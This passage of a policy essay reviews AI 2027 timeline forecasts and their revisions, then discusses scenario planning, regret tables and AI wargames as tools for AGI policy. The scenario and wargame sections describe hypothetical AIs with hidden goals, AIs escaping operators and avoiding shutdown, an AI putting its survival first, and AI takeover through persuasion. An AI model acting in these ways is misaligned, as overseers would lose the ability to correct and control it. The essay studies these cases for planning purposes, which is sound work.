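The team accepted much of this. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they blamed the poor fit to the past mostly on a bug, and said that fixing it moved the model's median back by nine months. They also agreed that the public graph was misleading, and praised the argument about rival curves, saying it would have suited their own blog. These corrections, along with fixes for problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and a few fixes of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's numbers. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent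 to about 30.

They decided that the 45 percent chance they had given superexponential growth was too low. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that it can reach one with a finite amount of computing power only if growth is faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument for some superexponential curve, but it does not justify the particular one they chose, which was titotal's main target.

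titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model like this. Lifland replied with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. Ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far away, and avoiding all costly commitments amounts to assuming that it may be near. A third party's reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, praises the technical investigation but finds titotal much too confident about the philosophical conclusions. Lifland is right that a government choosing between a quick policy and a slow one relies on some view of the date, even if nobody writes it down. But a model that moves by more than two years when people correct its mistakes is a poor basis for choosing a policy that works only if the date is right to within a year.

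### Slower than the story, then ahead of it

The group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. If that pace continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, rather than grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

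AI's boost to research, which drives the plot of AI 2027, was far behind the other measures. The team estimated that it was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Part of the gap arose because they had overestimated the boost at the start of the story.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported shorter forecasts in April. New data led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to lower his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second revision was a change of judgment about what the measurements mean, and someone less impressed could have kept a later date.

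By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a method that relied less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts with how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI doubled their speed (a multiplier of 2), that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

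The three authors still disagreed widely. Halstead's median date for an automated coder was January 2029, between the other two authors' medians. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI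 before 2028.

This is strong evidence of acceleration, but the exact date is still uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The update's simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. A model that assigned a probability under 4 percent to something that happened three months later was overconfident, so planners should allow for a wider range of dates than it produces, both earlier and later.

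Other observers also revised their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained skeptical.

### How a date can change the choice

Suppose a government can pursue only one of two policies. A treaty with monitored chips would be worth 10 if it is ready before AGI, but takes three years. An emergency power to halt training runs would be worth 5 and takes six months. Neither is worth anything if it comes too late. The numbers are invented:

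| Policy | Chance of being in time if AGI is far off | Expected value | Chance of being in time if AGI is near | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (worth 10, three years) | 80% | 8 | 40% | 4 |
| Emergency power (worth 5, six months) | 95% | 4.75 | 85% | 4.25 |

The treaty is clearly better with the later date and slightly worse with the earlier one. Because it is worth twice as much as the emergency power, the treaty is the better choice whenever its chance of being in time is more than half the emergency power's chance.

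This can matter in practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the August update, would have had to choose different policies if work began that month and both policies had to be ready before an automated coder. Under Lifland's forecast, the treaty had a better than even chance of being ready in time, so it was worth more than 5, the most the emergency power could be worth. Under Kokotajlo's, automated coders would probably arrive almost two years before the treaty was ready, but the emergency power had nearly a 90 percent chance of being ready in time.

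A government that has already started on the treaty should count only the time it still needs. If negotiators have done a year's work when the forecast timeline shortens, the chance of finishing in time might be 55 percent instead of 40. The treaty is then worth 5.5 and still beats the emergency power. A government that switched strategies with every update would lose the progress it had made.

The example also treats the date as fixed, though a pause could move it. If the emergency power let the government stop AI development long enough to raise the treaty's chance from 40 to 70 percent, the treaty alone would be worth 7, more than either policy alone at the early date. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward.

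### Sorting policies by their sensitivity to dates

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that make sense on any timeline from strategies that depend on one. They put technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination in the first group. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it is not. The table applies their distinction to some specific policies, and its entries are judgments:

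| Policy | AGI probably within two years | AGI probably more than five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Hire government experts who can test advanced models | Do it | Do it |
| Make companies report how much of their AI research AI does | Do it | Do it |
| Begin a treaty that needs three years of work | Only together with a pause | Do it |
| Create an emergency power to halt training | Pass it quickly, even if it is crude | Take time to write a better law |
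| Wait for job losses before expanding unemployment insurance | Too late | Possible, if the system is ready to expand |

One argument for planning for the early date in every case is that being unprepared for AGI would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues give this argument some weight but warn that it can justify almost any precaution. Rushed rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, hamper defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone ever knowing it was abandoned. If AGI came late, a crude emergency law would do some of this harm for years.

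They also wrote, early in 2026, that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is correct for the first two policies in the table, but the distinction matters greatly for a treaty that takes three years, because one begun in 2026 would be ready before 2030 and not by 2027.

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, they recommend setting triggers for reassessment. Planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Companies hold most of the data needed to check the second trigger, although Anthropic has published a graph of how far AI has automated the company's research and development.

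Different policies need different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem even before anyone releases it, so safety measures should respond to demonstrated abilities. Help for displaced workers can respond to effects on jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the systems that deliver it. Sarma and colleagues think support for research and innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

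They are wary of making any response automatic. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically each time. People argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it. A sensible compromise is for the trigger to require a review within a few weeks, with a list of options prepared in advance.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. In AI 2027, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A government that waited for the superhuman coder could still finish a six-month policy before superintelligence, but it would have to start a three-year policy long before the coder appeared.

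### Slipped dates and restored dates

Forecasts slipped in 2025, and whether that undermined a strategy drawn from AI 2027 depends on the reason. If a chip shortage had delayed everything by three years, the same fast takeoff could still follow, and a government would have more time to prepare. But the December 2025 model gave later dates largely because its authors expected less help from AI in the early stages of automating research. That change also weakened the case for emergency measures, since it suggested a slower approach to AGI with more warning. It gave no reason to think that misalignment would be easier to detect, so the case for alignment research was unaffected.

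The opposite mistake also appeared early. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because everything forecast for August had essentially happened by the end of September. But AI 2027 came out in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, about 83 percent of the predicted pace. The post also acknowledges that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

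Benchmark scores are weak evidence about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Lifland and the company Mechanize differ in this way.

The November evidence is much better because it concerns AI's contribution to AI research, which the fast takeoff depends on. It should make readers take that part of AI 2027 more seriously. But faster progress at Anthropic doesn't confirm the geopolitical part or support a strategy built around a single Chinese rival. In August the group conceded that China had probably not merged its AI projects or made computing power a top priority, both of which it does by mid-2026 in the story.

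The choice between racing and slowing down also depends on more than the date. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and the early date makes a pause urgent. Someone who accepted the date but thought alignment was going well could argue just as consistently that America should hurry to stay ahead of China.

Planners can avoid overreacting by writing down in advance how far a forecast would have to move before they changed policy. In the example, if the emergency power has an 85 percent chance of being in time, the treaty stops being the better choice when its own chance falls below 42.5 percent. A large drop in the treaty's chance, from 80 percent to 60, would not change the decision, but a small one, from 45 to 40, would reverse it.

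## Compare strategies across a varied set of futures

A strategy could work for every plausible AGI date and still fail because the future differed from AI 2027 in some other way. For example, AI progress might stall, or powerful models might become freely available. Scenario planners describe several contrasting futures and test each plan against all of them. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s.

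### How Shell used scenarios

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarizes a widely used scenario-planning method by Peter Schwartz, who once ran Shell's scenario team. A group first names the decision it faces, such as whether to build a factory. It then lists the outside forces that could affect the decision and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The scenarios differ in the forces that rank high on both. The group writes a plausible story for each scenario and tests each of its options against all of them.

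Shell's early scenarios showed that combining uncertainties is not enough to guide strategy. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) describes a trial in France based on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. Two answers to each gave four scenarios, but they suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. When Shell's top managers saw a similar set, they could not act on it either.

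Separating what was already settled from what was uncertain helped Shell's planners. Wack's example is that anyone who knows of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges can predict floods downstream several days ahead. Similarly, the planners looked at how much oil each exporting country had and how much oil income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the income, so those with the most oil had good reason to leave some in the ground, and a sharp rise in prices was very likely.

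In September 1972 the planners showed top management one family of scenarios with a supply crisis in 1975 and another with no crisis. One of the crisis-free scenarios needed three miracles: huge oil finds in every region at once, exporters willing to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. It showed managers how much had to go right for their usual expectations to hold. The planners had described the right kind of crisis, but it came in the fall of 1973 rather than in 1975.

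Shell's planners later added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. A government preparing for AGI in 2028 could do the same by working out what its preparations would be worth if AGI came in 2033 or 2043.

### Five futures from the British government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for Britain and the world. They differ on six uncertainties, which the office scores from 1 to 5:

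| Future | AI capability | Spread of development and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Security" covers whether people can control AI and how well they contain its misuse. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than 2026's.

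Take-Off closely resembles AI 2027. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, China is close behind, and the best AI has hidden goals. A memo about its behavior leaks, but people dismiss the warning under pressure to race. AI overtakes human experts in 2029, and the office leaves open whether catastrophe follows.

The other four futures cover possibilities that AI 2027 leaves out. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the chip supply and AI progress slows after 2028, but freely available models nearly match the best private ones. Criminals and governments use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Some AIs escape their operators and avoid shutdown, although nobody has built AGI. Merging the American labs would do little about any of this.

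In Transformation Economy, AI mostly does what its operators want, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and most of the profits leave Britain. America's victory in the AI race is part of Britain's problem. Augmented Growth is a happier future in which serious accidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards, though they struggle to check compliance. In Slow Burn, AI has less effect than people expected, and a market crash in 2028 briefly holds back the economy.

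The office assumes that the British government does nothing new in any of the five futures. Departments can then add a policy and ask where it works, where it fails, and who gains or loses. In AI 2027, by contrast, the policies are already part of the story, so readers can't easily try a different one.

This separation suits Britain better than the United States. Britain can treat the US-China rivalry mostly as a given, but an American decision to race would help create the hostile world of Take-Off. American planners would also have to ask which futures their policy makes more likely.

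The set has gaps too. The only future with a capability score of 5 has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a planner who used only this set would never test a strategy against a takeoff in which AI is easy to control, the most favorable case for racing.

Users can create further gaps by leaving scenarios out. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. That was reasonable for its question, but a plan to replace scarce staff with AI could work in all three scenarios and still fail in Slow Burn.

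### Ten endings from a European think tank

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. To build them, CFG started with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI, kept nine that it considered largely independent, and turned those into yes-or-no questions. Two of the questions are whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

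Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG removed sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the United States and China would not have an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research, which rules out 128 of the 512. It sorted the rest into about ten stories and revised them with help from about 20 experts.

In the Plateau scenario, progress has slowed by 2027, and the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the new model disappoints and investors flee, but cheap, useful AI continues to spread. In the other, the model succeeds, and a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cybercrime follows. Success leads to the worse ending. Which ending occurs depends on a technical result that no government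 can choose, so a government would have to prepare for both.

The remaining scenarios fill other gaps in AI 2027:

- In Big AI, a few companies dominate. One ending asks what would happen if even governments could not challenge them, whereas the President in AI 2027 can shut down companies' AGI projects.
- In Diplomacy, a major AI accident slows development. One ending has a cautious, controlled path to advanced AI, and in the other a pause gives way to renewed competition.
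- Arms Race can end in war or in a long standoff. CFG first assumed that there would be a war, but expert comments persuaded it to include both.
- Takeoff is the closest to AI 2027, but CFG added an ending with capable developers in many countries.

CFG finished the set in April 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, but actual progress has sped up. A stall could still come later, so changing the dates makes more sense than dropping the scenario.

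The set is also not fully independent of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's experts, and CFG used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a benchmark. At least two of CFG's other advisers helped with the British scenarios. So if all three projects feature a close race between America and China, their agreement is weaker evidence for such a race than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

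CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. It omitted this outcome to keep the set small and because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". A ban on open models will therefore look better than it should when tested against these scenarios.

### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of stories will miss important futures, and that scenario planning has no systematic way to compare policies. Their alternative, robust decision making, is for deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different events are, or which outcomes are best. The choice between racing and slowing down involves all three kinds of uncertainty.

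Analysts list the available policies, the uncertainties outside their control, and several ways of judging the results. A computer model combines these to produce hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analysts propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it does badly. They revise the strategy and search again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, both in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

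When Lempert and colleagues compared strategies for sustainable development across a varied set of futures, they found no fixed strategy that was robust. They turned to strategies that change as events unfold, but even their preferred one had a worst-case future. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since analysts can later examine a suspicious future and remove it.

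*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using this method for AI, arguing that companies' safety policies work well for controlling the companies' own releases but adapt poorly to outside shocks. The difficult part is building the simulation model. If it always assumes a fast takeoff, even a million runs would only vary the details of one scenario.

### A regret table

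An analyst can compare strategies by hand if there are only a few futures. A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any available strategy could have achieved. In the invented example below, hedging means continuing to develop AI at a moderate pace while preparing to stop. The government pays for alignment research, installs equipment to verify a treaty, and gives itself the power to halt training.

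| Strategy | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control and a rival is close | AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Slowing | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Hedging | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Best possible | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Subtracting each score from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Strategy | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control and a rival is close | AI progress stalls | Largest regret |
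|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Slowing | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Hedging | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The minimax regret rule picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is hedging. Someone who had read only AI 2027 would plan for the first future and choose slowing, while someone who had read only Aschenbrenner might plan for the second and choose racing. Neither would choose hedging, because it isn't the best strategy in either future.

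A simpler rule, max-min, picks the strategy with the best worst result. It also picks hedging here, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that the rule is often too conservative. If a fourth strategy scored 6.1 in every future, max-min would pick it over hedging, whose worst score is 6. Minimax regret would still pick hedging, because the fourth strategy scores 3.9 points below the best strategy in the second future.

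Minimax regret is also flawed, because the winner can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a plan to sabotage the rival's AI program, with scores of −2, 16 and 0. The best possible score in the second future rises from 10 to 16, so hedging's largest regret becomes 9. Racing's is still 8 and the sabotage plan's is 10, so racing now wins, although its scores haven't changed. Anyone using the rule should check whether the result changes when they remove the more extreme options.

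### Remote futures and half-measures

Neither the British office nor CFG says how likely its futures are. The office put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and CFG considered adding them but decided to focus on the decisions that lead to each future. A workshop that spends an hour on each future can easily end up treating them all as equally likely. Minimax regret ignores probabilities altogether. Suppose there were a far-fetched fourth future, with a one-in-a-million chance, in which hedging scored 0 and racing scored 10. Hedging's largest regret would then be 10, and it would lose to slowing as long as slowing did fairly well in that future.

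Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. Suppose AI progress has a 20 percent chance of stalling. Hedging then has the highest average score if the chance that AI is hard to control is between about 24 and 56 percent. Racing does better below that range, and slowing does better above it. Two officials who put the chance that AI is hard to control at 30 and 50 percent could therefore agree on hedging without settling their disagreement.

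By the same calculation, hedging can do worse than committing to one strategy when one future is much more likely than the others. If there is a 70 percent chance that AI is hard to control, a 10 percent chance that it is easy, and a 20 percent chance of a stall, slowing averages 7.0 and hedging 6.3. A government with good evidence for one future should plan mainly for that one.

Hedging may also be less effective than its scores in the table suggest. A moderate pace could be too slow to keep a lead and too fast to solve alignment. If hedging scored 3 in each of the first two futures, its largest regret would be 7, and slowing would rank first. The scores for hedging need at least as much scrutiny as those for racing and slowing, because it is easy to describe a compromise as having the benefits of both.

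The robust choice isn't always the middle one, either. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used minimax regret to compare climate policies across 100 versions of published models. Allowing for the possibility that a model was wrong favored policies that cut emissions faster. If losing control of AI were much worse than the invented scores suggest, the same rule could favor slowing down over hedging.

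### Whether scenarios improve decisions

There is little evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. Shell is the usual success story, but much of that story comes from Wack, who ran the program, and nobody knows how the company would have done without scenarios. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the 1972 scenarios. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and its planners concluded that those governments would react only after the crisis had begun. strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them.

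Studies of how using several scenarios affects people's forecasts have also had mixed results. The British office reports that departments use its scenarios widely, which shows demand for them but not that policies improved. Harvard Business Review (2013) notes that Shell's method was never really about prediction, so counting correct forecasts would be a poor test of it. A better test would give similar teams the same policy problem, with one scenario for some teams and a varied set for others, and compare how well their plans coped with futures that no team had seen.

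The case for a regret table holds even without this evidence, because a single scenario can't show how badly a strategy would do if the scenario were wrong. The table at least makes planners write that down, though they may not act on it.

### Forecasts as material for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimize around a single estimate. They would ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

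They rate growth in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of a particular year as weak ones. A planner building such a range could therefore treat growing computing power as a given in most futures, much as Wack treated rain that had already fallen, and vary the arrival date of AGI widely. At least one future should break this trend, because a war over Taiwan or a financial crash could interrupt it.

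Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning only for futures that seem comfortable and probable. In their view, preparing for a harder future often produces tools that work in easier ones. This is a good reason to include something like AI 2027 in the set, even for people who find it unlikely. But the tools don't always carry over. A huge national project to win a race would be largely wasted in Slow Burn. And a measure such as the three-year treaty deserves no credit in a future where AGI arrives before the measure is ready.

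## Use tabletop exercises and wargames

A planner with five or ten scenarios is still limited to what the scenarios' writers could think of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games about Berlin for American officials in 1961, pointed out that even a brilliant analyst can't list the ideas that would never occur to them. A tabletop exercise gets around this by having another person make the rival's decisions. People usually call an exercise about a conflict a wargame, and they use both names for AGI exercises.

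### How the AI Futures exercise runs

*AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's advertisement for a session in Munich, quotes the AI Futures Project's description of the game. It begins with a brief, and play starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. The project chose that moment because it was the last one that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

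Each player takes a role, such as the US government, the leading company's management, its safety team, China, the press or the AIs. Players try to do what their actor would realistically do, given what it knows and wants. Some goals are private. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. A dice roll set the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

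A full session takes three or four hours. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months of game time. Players bargain with one another and announce their actions. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions. If the president orders a cyberattack on DeepCent, for example, Reality might give it a 60 percent chance of success and roll dice.

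In the debrief, players can explain what they were hiding. In one AGI exercise, the Western AI kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities, and the horrified Western players assumed it was misaligned. It was aligned, and its player said afterward that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Without that conversation, the other players would have drawn the wrong lesson from the exercise.

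Kokotajlo and colleagues say the roughly 25 games behind AI 2027 forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. A game that starts from the April 2027 brief can help explore what happens next, such as whether a president would accept a treaty. It can't test whether the theft or the close race would happen, because both are part of the starting conditions.

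### Intelligence Rising and RAND's crisis games

A group of academics has been developing another game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe patterns that recurred when it was played, drawing on its facilitators' experience.

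RAND runs shorter games, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They usually play senior officials advising the president, and the crisis generally gets worse in the second of two turns. Girven reported that by late 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) each present one of the scenarios.

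| Exercise | Games | Players | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before AI 2027 | About a dozen in Adler's game | Cyberattacks in every game, superintelligence by the end of most |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 over four years | Teams for governments and companies | Races were destabilizing; countries made agreements that were hard to keep |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 is the usual range | Players split between countering China and seeking an understanding with it |
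| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all, 17 of them current or former officials | The response depended on who players thought was behind the attack |

In Two Moonshots, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already reached it and asks Washington for help. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's program or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of America's advantage for an entente. Predd and colleagues report that players' willingness to be aggressive depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The games therefore identified a belief that the choice between racing and bargaining depends on, but they didn't settle which to do.

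Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. If China was responsible, players considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, players wanted China in an international coalition, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks within days. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A week later in the story, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading worldwide. In all four games, players said it would help to have set up a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before the crisis.

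AI 2027 assumes that American officials know China took Agent-2, so they never have to choose between retaliating against Beijing and asking for its help. A reader could easily miss how much depends on this assumption. The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

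Other organizations have run similar games. The Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and its *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of that exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that RAND added about AI and biological threats.

### What players add to a story

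A scenario writer has to invent everyone's motives, and may have the Chinese government do whatever suits the plot. A person playing China in a tabletop exercise has reason to look for a better move. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues in a footnote that such exercises therefore produce stories "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that no actor has passed up an obviously better move. A commenter objected that real leaders also act on ego and whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. This is a fair reason not to treat players' moves as forecasts, although players can also act out of pride or anger.

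A game has this advantage only if someone plays the rival. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, some participants played China during a crisis over Chinese AGI. In Robot Insurgency, every player is an American official, so the game can show what Washington might want from Beijing but not whether Beijing would agree.

Players also surprise the people who run the games. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted they could control the superintelligences it would produce. In AI 2027, Agent-4 faces the same difficulty and overcomes it, which makes the race ending possible. Anyone relying on that ending can now investigate a specific technical question, whether an AI like Agent-4 could align its own successor.

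Repeating a game shows a range of outcomes that a single scenario can't. The AI Futures Project reports that governments in these games sometimes hand power to the leading company without noticing. The AI may be aligned or misaligned, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a third world war.

### What the designer puts in

The designers of Intelligence Rising built the game to simulate a race among rival states and companies, so it is not surprising that players race. Axios went too far when it wrote that the game "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Players' attempts to escape the race are more informative, because their brief doesn't include an agreement.

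A player in two of the AI Futures Project's games saw how much a leader's brief can affect the outcome. In the first, the American president was competent and deeply worried about AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried leader was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the United States, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and refused to bargain. It had been weak in the first game too, when it couldn't get even Brazil to support its counterproposal to the American deal. There was only one game of each kind, so the players may account for some of the difference. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

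The choice of roles also matters. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer, reviews The Endgame, a game for about 40 people. The game's creator had dropped the European Union as a role because its players found little to do. The reviewer suspects that having only two states presupposes a conflict between them, and in the session reviewed, America and China soon went to war. A game adapted to a new subject can also retain the original designer's assumptions. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version of the AI 2027 exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, held in Warsaw in September 2025. Moves by the great powers repeatedly overrode the leaders' campaigns. This may be realistic, but it may also reflect the original game's focus on great powers.

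The facilitator's rulings also affect the outcome. The Endgame set no explicit limits on what a company or country could do in a turn, so the game master had to decide on the spot what was possible. In the game with the worried Chinese leader, the AIs gained much of their power through persuasion, and the player who described it wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Another problem is that a person has to play an AI much smarter than any person. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be.

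Players also come to the games with scenarios in mind. The Munich organizer asked people to spend at least ten minutes with AI 2027 beforehand, and the Montréal group recommended it as background reading. Because AI 2027 now influences the games, and earlier games helped shape it, a new game that turns out like the scenario is weak evidence that the scenario is right.

Finally, the samples are small and uneven. The third run of Robot Insurgency had 11 analysts and one official, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and want many more runs before judging which policies are best.

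### Eight races in ten games

Suppose a ministry runs ten games from one brief, in which an American company is two months ahead of China and China has a stolen copy of the company's best model. If the players choose to race in eight of the ten, the ministry would be wrong to report an 80 percent chance of a race, because every game started from the same assumptions.

The 80 percent figure is at best the chance of a race if the brief comes true. If the brief has a 10 percent chance of coming true, it contributes 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, to the overall chance of a race. The other 90 percent of futures could add anything from 0 to 90 points, so the overall chance could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. Running ninety more games from the same brief would hardly narrow that range, since they would provide no evidence about the other futures or about how likely the brief is.

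The 80 percent figure is uncertain. Even if the ten games were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 percent. But the games share a brief, often a facilitator, and players from the same professional circles, so they provide less information than ten independent games would. They also show how people act in an afternoon exercise with no lives at stake.

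The ministry would learn more by changing one thing in the brief. It could run ten more games in which both countries already have equipment for verifying a treaty, and assign players to the two versions at random. If races fell from eight to three, the equipment might well be the reason, though a gap at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time even if the equipment made no difference. Smith and colleagues have proposed a similar change to Robot Insurgency, which would let future players identify the attacker quickly.

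### Vietnam and Proud Prophet

In the 1960s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the SIGMA series of wargames on Vietnam. Two of them, in April and September 1964, tested whether gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The team playing Hanoi kept up its support despite the bombing, and the American side got drawn in more deeply without winning.

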